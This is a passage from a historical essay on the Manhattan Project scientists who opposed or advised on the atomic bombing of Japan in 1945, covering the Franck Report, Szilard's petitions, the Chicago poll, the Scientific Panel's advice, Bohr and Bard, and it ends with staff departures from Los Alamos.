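*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) first argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. British scientists already knew the basic facts, and Soviet scientists had understood the main implications of nuclear power in 1940. The Americans could not corner the world's uranium either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had large deposits. The committee thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start,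 and eight or ten to draw level.

The Franck Report argued that a larger stockpile would not make Americans safe either. An enemy who feared being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities and setting them off together. The committee calculated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles. Without an international agreement, it thought the only defence was to scatter the country's people and factories until no 500 square miles were worth attacking. The committee knew how hard this would be, and included it to show what the United States would face if nobody controlled the weapon.

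The committee therefore considered international control essential. It also thought control achievable, because every great power had reason to fear atomic war and the only obstacle was mutual distrust. How the bomb was first revealed would matter greatly, since a country that had secretly built it and suddenly dropped it on a city would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It did not rule out bombing Japan afterwards, perhaps following an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

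The Franck Report also argued that if control was hopeless and an arms race inevitable, the United States should delay the start of the race, because in five or six years new production methods could provide a substantial stockpile. Bombing Japan would start the race too soon, but the report acknowledged that a demonstration would start it too. Its objection to a surprise attack held whether or not control was possible, but its proposal for a demonstration made sense mainly if it was.

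The Franck Report's technical forecast was good, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Its argument about trust is harder to assess. Soviet spies had reported on the project during the war, so Stalin's government already knew its allies were hiding a bomb from it. A demonstration could not have undone that, though it might have made American promises about the future somewhat easier to believe.

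The committee also doubted that Americans would support the surprise use of such an indiscriminate weapon, since polls had shown that they opposed using poison gas on Japan even to shorten the war. American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb* reports that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings in a Gallup poll on 26 August 1945. This result counts against the committee's prediction but is not a fair test of it, because the prediction was about a public that understood the bomb's effects. The people Gallup questioned had just seen the war end, and their government had repeatedly assured them that the targets were military.

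Kirstein calls the report's arguments tactical rather than ethical. The committee certainly wrote for officials who would be thinking about the national interest. Its private reasons may have been different, since Gest cites the historian Alice Kimball Smith's finding that its members found the moral argument convincing. An Army censor blotted out a sentence that came close to making the moral argument, which Wellerstein (2012) later deciphered in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. It expressed the fear that an early, unannounced attack might make other nations "regard us as a nascent Germany" (Wellerstein is slightly unsure of "nascent"). He points out that the sentence had no bearing on security.

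### Franck's trip to Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, hoping to give it to Stimson. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the Secretary was out of town, so Franck left the report with an assistant.

Compton attached a note criticising the report. He wrote that it ignored the lives the bomb would probably save, and that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. The second point was a serious reply, because Compton wanted to prevent a future atomic war as much as Franck did. He thought people would need to see what the weapon did to a city, while Franck thought attacking one would ruin the chance of an agreement.

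Compton also made the report sound more absolute than it was. Kirstein shows that Compton's summary left out the conditions under which Franck's committee would have accepted the bombing of Japan. On 26 June George Harrison, who chaired the Interim Committee when Stimson was away, told Stimson that the Chicago scientists opposed using the bomb against any enemy at that time. Stimson therefore knew that the report existed, but historians cannot say whether he read it. If he relied on Harrison, he never learned of those conditions.

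By then the Scientific Panel had rejected a demonstration. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that the Chicago scientists "were surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall", because they could write to Washington or go there but never got a reaction.

### The petition and its two versions

In July Szilard tried a different argument, basing his petition on "purely moral considerations". Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter*, explained to colleagues at other sites that arguments from expediency needed a full analysis of the postwar world and did not belong in a short petition. He thought it important for scientists to go on record even if they had little chance of changing anything. He wrote that many scientists blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although those Germans would have risked their lives and the scientists risked only the displeasure of the people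 in charge.

Franck's committee would have had less reason to object if bombing a city had made international control easier, but Szilard's objection did not depend on that. The 3 July version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it.

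Szilard rewrote the petition to win more support, and the new version was ready on 17 July. Meanwhile scientists at Oak Ridge were writing their own.

| Petition | Signatures | What the signers asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 3 July | 59 | No use of atomic bombs in the present phase of the war |
| Oak Ridge, 13 July | 18 | No use until Japan had received convincing warnings of a new weapon |
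| Oak Ridge, July | 67 | A description and demonstration of the weapon, and a chance for Japan to surrender, before unrestricted use |
| Chicago, 17 July | 70 | No use unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and refused them; the President to weigh the moral responsibilities himself |

Compton later claimed that the first version of Szilard's petition had rejected any use of the bomb, and that other scientists had forced Szilard to approve its use after a warning. Kirstein replies that the two versions are strikingly similar and that both allowed for an attack if Japan refused to surrender. He is right that the first version did not rule out the bomb entirely. In it, Szilard wrote that an attack could not be justified "at least not unless" Japan had heard the terms and had a chance to accept them.

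But Kirstein understates the change. In the first version, a Japanese refusal would lead only to a "re-examination" of the American position, and the closing request to the President contained no exception. In the final version Szilard put the exception into the request and admitted that the country might be "forced to resort to the use of atomic bombs". He also dropped the passages about ruthlessness and added a warning that rival powers might threaten each other's cities after the war. This brought the petition closer to the Franck Report, although he told Compton that it dealt only with the moral issue.

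The concession mattered because the government could nearly satisfy the new request and still bomb Japan. On 26 July the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which publicly stated their terms and promised the Japanese a peaceful life. Japan did not accept. Szilard could have objected that the terms were not detailed enough because they left out the Emperor's future. But if Truman had read the petition in early August, he could have replied that he had already done most of what it asked. The declaration would not have satisfied the Oak Ridge scientists who wanted a warning about a new weapon, because it threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning an atomic bomb.

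Accounts give from 67 to 71 signatures for the final Chicago petition. People signed nine separate copies, with between two and fourteen names on each, so it was easy to miss a few. Szilard reported 67, which is also the number on the receipt kept with his file copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). Some writers also leave Szilard out of the total or count him twice. Kirstein found seventy names, Szilard and 69 others, on the composite list in the National Archives. That is the best figure because it is based on identified people.

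The petition's signers included ten women, at least a dozen people who worked in biology or health, the physicist Eugene Wigner, and an assistant director of the laboratory. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed. The other five had gone further than the petition by asking for a demonstration of the bomb, but they had done so in a confidential report rather than in a petition written like a public appeal to conscience.

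### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Wigner took a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge, where it quickly found supporters. Military authorities then stopped its circulation because it implied that the project would soon have a usable weapon. Gest later counted the signatures in the archives and found 67 on the petition he had signed and 18 on the 13 July petition. Kirstein gives a total of 87 for Oak Ridge, probably because he includes two men who signed an opposing petition.

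Those two were George Parker, a chemist, and D. S. Ballantine. They accused Szilard of endangering security and said they shared the feelings of people with sons and daughters fighting in the Pacific. They expected future generations to regard the bomb as an ordinary weapon. In a separate letter to Compton on 16 July, Parker added that an impressive victory would help tame the Soviet Union. Although Ballantine had wanted to use the bomb, by September he had signed a petition criticising Groves for telling the public that an American atomic monopoly would guarantee victory in a future war.

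Szilard relied on Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian refugee, to circulate the petition at Los Alamos. According to a note in *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (Szilard, 1945), he sent Teller the standard covering letter without filling in the name. Teller consulted Oppenheimer and did not circulate the petition. Long afterwards, he told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists knew too little about politics and had no business meddling in it. He said he was ashamed to have given in.

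Teller's reply to Szilard at the time differs from his later account. He wrote that the best hope was to let people know the facts about the bomb, and that using it in combat might even be the best way to convince everyone that another war would be fatal. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin's view that Teller and Oppenheimer may never have disagreed about this. If so, Teller needed little persuading, and his later claim that his good intentions were overruled is unreliable. He became the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb and fell out badly with Oppenheimer, which gave him a reason to remember the conversation as he did.

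It is also unclear whether Oppenheimer banned the petition. Kirstein writes that he thwarted its distribution, but Gest found evidence only that he dissuaded Teller. Either way, the effect on junior scientists at Los Alamos was the same, because no copy circulated there.

### How the petition failed to reach Truman

Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, and Szilard's colleagues pressed him to agree. On 19 July Szilard gave it to Compton, with the signed copy in a sealed envelope for whoever was authorised to open the President's mail. Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy. Nichols forwarded it to Groves on 25 July, the day the Army ordered that the first bomb be used as soon as weather permitted after about 3 August.

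Nichols recommended sending the papers on to the President "with the proper comments". He thought this would encourage scientists with political ideas to stick to the proper channels. He assured Groves that, taken together, the papers generally supported the existing plans. Groves kept them for about a week and delivered them to Stimson's office on 1 August, where Harrison put them in a secret file.

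The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History states that Stimson was still in Europe when the papers arrived. This is probably wrong. Kirstein writes that Stimson had already returned from Potsdam, and Gest dates his return to 30 July in one part of his account, although another part places Stimson in Europe. Truman was abroad until 7 August and never saw the petition. There is no sign that Stimson saw it either.

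In a May 1946 memorandum, Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, gave three reasons why nobody had sent the papers to the White House: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and Truman was out of the country. The last reason was weak, since officials had got news of the July test to him at Potsdam within a day. The panel did tell the Interim Committee that some colleagues wanted a purely technical demonstration, but it also advised against one. Arneson also misdescribed the petition as a request not to use the bomb in the war at all.

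After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition. Groves's office had it reclassified as secret, and an officer explained that readers might otherwise conclude there had been dissension in the project. The AEC declassified Szilard's own copy in 1957. Szilard later wrote a story, "My Trial as a War Criminal", in which Soviet occupiers prosecute him for Hiroshima and he offers the petition in his defence. The prosecutor objects that Szilard should have known better than to hand it to the head of the project.

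### What happened to the signers

Szilard had told his colleagues that they could protest without serious risk. He was mostly right about the risk of prison or dismissal. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. Groves looked for a reason to punish Szilard, and asked Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had leaked secrets to the British, but nothing came of it.

However, officials made two lists of the signers after the war. The lists gave their jobs, marked each signer "Important" or "Not Important", and often noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that the lists were meant for administrative retaliation. They may have been, but the departure dates are weak evidence, since much of the wartime staff was leaving Chicago anyway.

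The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signers were able to continue in weapons work. Many could not get clearance, and others still objected to the work. Both are forms of selection, but the effect was not uniform. Wigner, who had signed, became research director at Oak Ridge in 1946, though he was far more famous than most of the other signers, many of whom held junior posts.

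### The Chicago poll

Compton wanted to know the views of laboratory staff who had not signed a petition, so he had Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, conduct a poll. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports that Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to individual members of their groups. Each voter put the number of his or her preferred option in an envelope. Daniels received 150 ballots, from about two-thirds of the academic staff outside the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, which he did not poll.

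| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the militarily most effective way to bring about surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
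| 4. Give a public experimental demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could claim that the poll supported them. About 85 per cent of the voters (127 people) rejected option 1, the closest to what the government planned. But about 87 per cent (131 people) chose options 1, 2 or 3, all of which eventually allowed full use. Nichols added options 1 and 2 together and reported that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* added options 2 and 3 and found that 72 per cent favoured a demonstration before full use.

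The poll is hard to interpret because, as Kirstein notes, people at the time used "military demonstration in Japan" to mean several things. It could mean an attack on a military target with few civilians nearby, or it could be a euphemism for bombing a city. Some of the 69 who chose it may have imagined an explosion over empty land or water. If they all did, 124 of the 150 voters, or 83 per cent, wanted to begin with a harmless demonstration. If they all meant an attack on a city, only 55 did, or 37 per cent. On that reading, an official could have described Hiroshima as the demonstration and the three days before Nagasaki as the renewed opportunity to surrender.

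The words "before full use" suggest that most voters expected something more limited than the destruction of a city, though the wording doesn't show whether they expected anyone to die. The safest conclusion is that a large majority wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before the United States used the bomb without restraint.

Only 19 people in the poll chose option 4 or 5, which ruled out military use, yet 59 had signed the petition of 3 July. At least 40 of those signers must therefore have missed the poll or chosen an option that allowed the bomb's eventual use. This supports Kirstein's view that few of the protesters were unconditionally opposed to using the bomb. But the poll did not measure support for Szilard's final petition, because none of the options mentioned publishing the terms of surrender.

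One transcript of Daniels's memorandum dates the ballot to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the poll before the bomb test of Monday 16 July. The last Thursday before the test was 12 July, the date historians usually give, and a typist could easily have misread a 2 as an 8. The voters therefore did not yet know whether the bomb worked, so Daniels's question asked about "any new weapons that may develop" (reproduced in Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*).

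### Could a demonstration have worked?

The case for a demonstration depends on its purpose. Franck's committee wanted one that would impress the Allied nations and make international control easier. The Scientific Panel was concerned with ending the war, so it considered a demonstration for the Japanese government instead, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016). The panel could have been right that no demonstration would make Japan surrender and still not have addressed the Franck committee's argument.

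One possibility was a night explosion over Tokyo Bay. Oppenheimer had told the Interim Committee on 31 May that the visual effect of an atomic bombing would be tremendous, and Japan's leaders could have seen it from the capital. If they still refused to surrender, the United States could have gone on to attack a city. The demonstration would have used up one of only two bombs the Americans had ready in early August, with a third expected later that month, and would have prolonged the war by some days.

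The strongest evidence that a demonstration would have failed is that Japan did not surrender immediately after the destruction of Hiroshima. It offered to do so only on 10 August, after the Soviet Union had entered the war and a second bomb had hit Nagasaki. Defenders of a demonstration can reply that the leaders in Tokyo needed time to find out what had happened in Hiroshima, but would have seen an explosion over the bay for themselves. Still, Franck's committee had doubted that even attacks with the first bombs would break Japan's resistance, and anyone who agreed had little reason to expect more from a harmless explosion. I think a demonstration alone would probably not have ended the war, though it would have served Franck's purpose better than the panel's.

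### Could any protest have changed the outcome?

Szilard did not expect his petition to stop the bombing. Gest, who signed a petition, came to agree with the historian Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum to be stopped. The dates support them, since Franck finished his report ten days after the Interim Committee made its recommendation, and Szilard's final petition left Chicago less than three weeks before Hiroshima.

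Ralph Bard's case suggests that better access would not have been enough. Bard was undersecretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee. On 27 June he proposed warning Japan two or three days before an attack and offering to let it keep the Emperor. After resigning, he met Truman and argued that the naval blockade made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully, and the plans went ahead. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had also considered a demonstration but decided it would not suffice after such a terrible war.

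But officials could change parts of the plan. Stimson took Kyoto, Japan's ancient capital, off the target list because of its cultural treasures. By July the scientists could hardly have prevented the bombing, but if someone as senior as Stimson had taken up their case with the same determination, Truman might have agreed to mention the bomb in the Potsdam Declaration or to choose a less crowded target.

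Their work had more influence after the war. Members of Franck's committee helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1945, with Rabinowitch as an editor. In January 1946 he asked the Army to release the Franck Report, as part of a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. The Army agreed but cut several passages, including the committee's plea to treat the bomb's use as a question of long-range national policy. The *Bulletin* published the cut version that May.

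## The four scientists who advised on using the bomb

Franck had to leave his report with an assistant, and Szilard's petition ended up in a secret file. The four physicists on the Scientific Panel, however, met with the Secretary of War and answered his questions. If that kind of access lets scientists influence how a government uses a weapon, these four should have been able to.

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), officials created the panel because they wanted technical expertise and hoped to appease discontented scientists on the project. Compton ran the Met Lab, Lawrence led the work on separating uranium at Berkeley, and Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos, where Fermi was now one of his senior colleagues. Other physicists respected all four, who had spent years making the project succeed. The panel did not include Szilard or Franck.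 If its views turned out to be close to the government's, the choice of members could explain much of that.

### What the committee had already settled

The panel spent 31 May with the Interim Committee, Groves and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) summarises an agenda that included secrecy, the Soviet Union, the bomb's effect on Japan and the problem of "undesirable scientists". Groves complained that some scientists were indiscreet and perhaps disloyal, and the committee agreed to remove them from the project, but only after the bomb had been tested or used.

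Lawrence suggested over lunch that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Gosling reports that the group discussed the idea and rejected it. The U.S. Army's history of the decision lists objections officials raised then and later. One was that a demonstration that failed after a public warning would be worse than none, and Stimson thought a dud was a real possibility. Byrnes feared that the Japanese would move American prisoners of war to the site. Also, only two bombs would be ready by August, and Groves thought he needed both to end the war.

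The committee then agreed that the target should be a vital war plant with many workers and their houses close around it. Burr cites Bernstein's view that this was an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since the houses would contain women and children.

The discussion of the Soviet Union was more open. Oppenheimer favoured telling the Russians about the project in general terms, and Marshall wondered about inviting two Russian scientists to the first test. Byrnes objected that Stalin would then ask to become a partner. According to Gosling, the participants concluded that the United States should try to stay ahead in nuclear weapons in case international relations got worse.

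The next day the committee heard from executives of the companies that had built and run the plants, then unanimously recommended that the United States use the bomb as soon as possible, against a military target surrounded by other buildings, and without warning Japan what kind of weapon it was. Stimson later wrote that he had reached similar conclusions independently. The panel gave its written advice on 16 June, fifteen days after the committee made its recommendation.

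### The advice of 16 June

The panel's reply, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), is little more than a page long. The scientists began by stating that the first use of the bomb should promote good international relations and that they had an obligation to help save American lives in the war with Japan. Three numbered paragraphs follow.

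The panel first recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China, before any attack, that the United States had made considerable progress on atomic weapons and might use them in the war. It also wanted the government to ask those countries how they could cooperate so that the bomb would improve international relations. This went well beyond what Byrnes had been willing to accept on 31 May.

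The panel then reported that scientists disagreed about whether to demonstrate the bomb or use it militarily. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others wanted to save American lives by immediate military use, and cared more about preventing war than about eliminating this one weapon. The panel members felt closer to the second group. They could propose no technical demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

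In the last paragraph, the panel wrote that scientists had no right of ownership over atomic energy. It said that they were among the few citizens who had been able to think about the problem, but that they had "no claim to special competence" in solving its political, social and military aspects.

This disclaimer is hard to reconcile with what comes just before it. Physicists could judge whether a bomb would work and how far away people would see it, but the panel also judged whether the sight of it would make Japan's leaders surrender, which was a political and military question. Oppenheimer admitted in testimony in 1954 that "we didn't know beans about the military situation". They had not known whether Japan might surrender for other reasons or whether an invasion was inevitable.

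The panel also set a demanding test for a demonstration by requiring that it be *likely* to end the war. Its members did not ask whether a demonstration had a fair chance of doing so with acceptable drawbacks, or say how likely an attack on a city was to end the war. They may still have been right about Japan, but someone who began by assuming that the government should avoid bombing a city if it could would have put the burden of proof on those who wanted to bomb one.

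### What the government did with it

| The panel's advice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tell Britain | Britain was already a partner in the project, and agreed to the bomb's use in early July |
| Tell Russia and invite suggestions | On 24 July Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not call it atomic or ask for suggestions |
| Tell France and China and invite suggestions | Nothing, as far as the record shows |
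| Use the bomb directly, with no demonstration first | The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August |

The advice about Britain was redundant. As the U.S. State Department's editors note, the wartime Quebec agreement already required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb on anyone. On 21 June, the Interim Committee recommended cancelling that requirement.

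The government did what the panel advised about a demonstration, but it had decided before the panel replied, so the panel's agreement is not evidence of influence. That agreement did make dissent easier to dismiss, since the committee's secretary later listed the panel among his reasons for not sending Szilard's petition to the White House.

The panel's advice on Russia is a better test of its influence, because there it asked for something the committee had been reluctant to do. The advice had some effect. Burr reports that on 21 June the committee recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at the coming conference of Allied leaders. But the panel was not the only influence. Harrison told Stimson on 26 June that many of the scientists, whether or not they supported the Franck Report, wanted Stalin to hear about the bomb before its use.

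But the proposal was weakened as it moved up to Truman. The panel had wanted to ask other governments how to cooperate, while the committee only wanted to inform Stalin. On 3 July, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, a chapter of an official history, Stimson suggested telling Stalin that the bomb could become a force for peace with proper agreements. Truman left that out too, so the part of the advice meant to prevent an arms race never reached Stalin.

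Truman may also have misunderstood what sort of attack his advisers had in mind. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that the victims would be soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman really believed this, though most scholars disagree. Bernstein and the historian Richard Frank, among others, think he either did not grasp the bomb's power or deceived himself.

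The panel was not to blame for what the President wrote in his journal, but its members had heard the committee choose a factory surrounded by houses as a target, and they wrote of "direct military use" without mentioning civilians. Estimating how many people a bomb would kill in such a place was much closer to their expertise than judging the psychology of the Japanese government.

### Why the panel agreed

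Only Oppenheimer signed the advice, on behalf of the panel, and it contains no separate opinions. On 31 May, Lawrence had suggested a demonstration, and Compton recalled in his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that Lawrence was the last of them to give up hope of finding one that would work. Fermi's view in June is harder to establish. The panel was therefore probably less united than the word "we" in its advice suggests, though nobody dissented in writing.

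Perhaps they simply agreed on the merits, and there is good evidence that two of them did. Days before the panel replied on 16 June, Compton had argued in a note on the Franck Report that without military use the world would have no adequate warning of the next war. Oppenheimer had told Wilson's meeting months earlier that a peace designed in ignorance of the bomb would not last. Someone outside the project could have accepted either man's reasons. Oppenheimer also testified that "we always assumed if they were needed, they would be used", which suggests that he was not neutral at the start. The evidence for Lawrence is weaker, because we know that he gave way but not which argument persuaded him.

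The four scientists may have answered only the question the committee put to them, which Compton remembered as whether they could devise a demonstration that seemed likely to end the war without using the bomb on people. That would explain the high standard they applied. An adviser who can refuse only by inventing a successful alternative will usually approve the plan. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, writes that neither the panel nor the committee seriously considered the Franck Report's proposals on international control. The panel largely deserves this criticism, because it described the Franck committee's fear about negotiations and then sided with that committee's opponents without explaining why.

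But the panel went beyond the question it was asked. Its reply began by recommending a diplomatic approach to four governments, which nobody had requested. It could also have written that the decision to use the bomb at all needed more thought.

Or they may have been protecting their access. They had reason to be careful, since they had been present when the committee discussed removing undesirable scientists, and Oppenheimer's past associations gave him more to lose than the others. The modesty of the final paragraph could reflect a wish to be consulted again, but it could also be sincere. No letter or diary from June shows any of the four hiding an objection to keep his place, so this explanation remains a suspicion.

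The most likely account combines the first two. Compton and Oppenheimer already favoured military use, the form of the question made it easy for Lawrence and perhaps Fermi to go along, and officials had chosen all four from among the project's leaders. Serving on the panel need not have changed anyone's mind, so the case is fairly good evidence of selection but poor evidence of absorption.

### Bohr and the two leaders

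A year earlier, Niels Bohr had access to more powerful people. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British team as a consultant. He thought Roosevelt and Churchill should tell Stalin about the project before the bomb was ready, because otherwise the Soviets would see it as a threat and an arms race would follow. He was not asking them to stop work or to spare anyone from attack.

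Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew both Bohr and Roosevelt, took the idea to the president, who seemed interested. Bohr's meeting with Churchill in London on 16 May 1944 went badly. Churchill spent much of it arguing with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and could not see why a bigger bomb should change the principles of war. Roosevelt met Bohr for more than an hour on 26 August and left him believing they agreed.

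In September Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York state. They initialled a note rejecting the suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb in order to bring it under international control, and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr was leaking nothing, particularly to the Russians. Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Cherwell and others vouched for Bohr, and he stayed free. Bohr wrote another memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945, but the President died before Bohr could deliver it.

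Bohr's case shows that the panel's late start cannot fully explain its lack of influence. He met Churchill and Roosevelt, the two men who could have acted on his advice, about a year before the first bomb test. Roosevelt received him warmly, but both leaders rejected his advice because they wanted to keep the bomb to themselves.

The idea of international control survived elsewhere in the government. On 30 September 1944 Bush and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum on the danger of an arms race, the limits of secrecy and the need for international inspection. According to Burr, the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg trace it to the two men's worry about Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that Britain and America could keep a monopoly. Although both men held official posts, they did not get much further. The notes of the Interim Committee (1945) record that on 19 July they presented a tentative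 paper on control through the United Nations. With their agreement, the committee put off discussing it until after the Potsdam conference, and the order to use the bomb went out on 25 July.

### Bard's memorandum

Ralph Bard was the only member of the Interim Committee to dissent in writing. On 27 June he proposed warning Japan, and his main reason, given in *Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard, Undersecretary of the Navy* (Bard, 1945), was America's position as "a great humanitarian nation". He also suspected that Japan was looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that after the Potsdam conference, American emissaries could meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the coast of China, explain Russia's position, tell them something about atomic power and pass on any assurances about the Emperor that Truman chose to give.

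Bard conceded that nobody in the country could say much about the chances of success. "The only way to find out is to try it out," he wrote. Neither he nor the panel knew what would move Japan's leaders. The panel took this as a reason to go ahead with military use, while Bard wanted to try something else first. He understated the risks when he claimed that the country had nothing in particular to lose. A warning could have deprived American aircrews of surprise, and Byrnes would have raised the issue of prisoners of war again, although a private approach would not have used up a bomb.

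He began the memorandum by saying that he had felt Japan should have a warning ever since he came into contact with the programme. If that is true, he already felt this on 1 June, when he joined the committee's unanimous recommendation against a warning. He went along with it for nearly four weeks, and anyone who read the recommendation during that time would have counted him as a supporter. This is another reason not to read too much into the panel's unanimity.

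The well-known story that Bard then argued his case with Truman in person may be untrue. According to Burr, the historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence for the meeting, but Bernstein notes that Bard later denied it and finds support for the denial in the White House appointment logs. If the meeting never happened, Bard took his case no higher than Stimson.

Other officials were already working on a different kind of warning. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Committee of Three* (1945) show that Stimson read out a draft memorandum on it the day before Bard wrote. The version printed in the department's records concluded that the Allies should give Japan a carefully timed warning and call on it to surrender. This warning became the Potsdam Declaration, which did not mention the bomb. A draft that reached Truman also promised that Japan could keep the Emperor. Byrnes was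 inclined to cut that promise, and the final text left it out after Cordell Hull, a former Secretary of State, objected to it. So even Stimson, the minister in charge of the bomb, could not get all he wanted. Bard's failure therefore reflects how few people had a decisive voice in July 1945, Byrnes among them, more than the weakness of dissent.

### The warning of August

At the same 19 July meeting, the Interim Committee agreed to ask the panel for a detailed programme of future research, with estimates of the people and money it would need. The panel set to work on the programme. On 17 August, two days after Japan announced its surrender, Oppenheimer also sent Stimson a letter about a question the panel had not been asked. In *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) gave their view of whether better weapons would make the country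 safe.

They were convinced that much more effective weapons were possible, and thought the technical prospects of a "super bomb" quite favourable. They could propose no effective military defence against atomic weapons and firmly believed that nobody would find an adequate one. They could not promise that the United States would stay ahead over the next decades, or that a lead would protect it from "the most terrible destruction". They therefore believed that the nation's safety could not rest wholly or even mainly on its scientific or technical skill, and that only making future wars impossible could secure it. They urged the government to make all the international arrangements this required, and told Stimson he was welcome to share their views with the public.

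The Franck committee had made much the same argument about stockpiles in June. The panel had already claimed in June to care most about preventing war, so this was not exactly a reversal. But the panel now stated the danger without weighing it against the lives of American soldiers. This was easier to write because the war was over and the letter did not ask the government to give up anything it was about to do.

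The panel called its recommendation unanimous, though the members had disagreed about the wording. The historian Gregg Herken's *Notes for Chapter Eight*, compiled for *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, his book on Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Teller, quote a sentence that Lawrence wanted to add. It said that as long as the country needed strong armed forces, it must stockpile atomic weapons and develop them intensively, and could probably keep its supremacy for a number of years. The final letter mentions neither stockpiling nor supremacy. Lawrence had held out longest for a demonstration, and now he was the most eager to build more bombs. These views were consistent, since someone can want their country to be well armed and still hope it won't have to bomb a city. His case suggests that the scientists' views on Hiroshima are a poor guide to whether they were doves or hawks.

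The letter suggests that the panel did not write only to please. But an official who wanted a larger weapons programme could accept the first paragraph, in which four eminent physicists promised better bombs, and dismiss the rest as politics, a subject in which the same four had disclaimed any special competence two months before.

Harrison recorded on 18 August that Byrnes, now Secretary of State, had asked him to tell Oppenheimer that an international agreement was not practical for the time being, and that he and his colleagues should press on with their work. Stimson was more receptive to the idea of an agreement. On 11 September, shortly before he retired, he advised Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly about controlling the bomb. It is hard to tell how much the panel influenced him, since he had already warned Truman in April that the weapon might destroy modern civilisation.

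Byrnes opposed him again. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), from 10 October, record him saying he had begged Stimson not to recommend discussing international consultation in the President's message on atomic energy. He felt closest to Groves's views, and thought the government did not yet know enough about atomic energy or the future world situation to discuss cooperation. But Truman had sent the message to Congress a week earlier, promising talks first with Britain and Canada and then with other nations.

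## Who left and who stayed when the weapons laboratories became permanent

When Byrnes told Oppenheimer in August 1945 that he and his colleagues should press on, many of those colleagues were about to leave. The war was no longer a reason to stay. A physicist at Los Alamos could return to a university, campaign for control of the bomb, stay and improve the weapons, or leave and come back occasionally as a paid consultant. Some did more than one of these.

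### The exodus from Los Alamos

Technical work almost stopped after Japan surrendered, according to *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), an official account written in 1946 and 1947. The staff disagreed about what the laboratory was now for. A group led by one of its most senior members thought it should become a monument, others wanted it to do only peaceful research, and others thought it had to go on making weapons. Oppenheimer resigned in October. His successor was Norris Bradbury, a physicist and naval officer who had directed the assembly of the non-nuclear parts of the first test bomb. Bradbury agreed to serve for six months and stayed for 25 years.

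*Norris Bradbury, the man who made Los Alamos* (Bartman, 2024) reports that about 1,400 of some 3,000 wartime staff stayed, so about 53 per cent left. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says nearly two in three left. Truslow and Smith write that 150 people made up an eighth of the staff in 1946, which implies a total of about 1,200.

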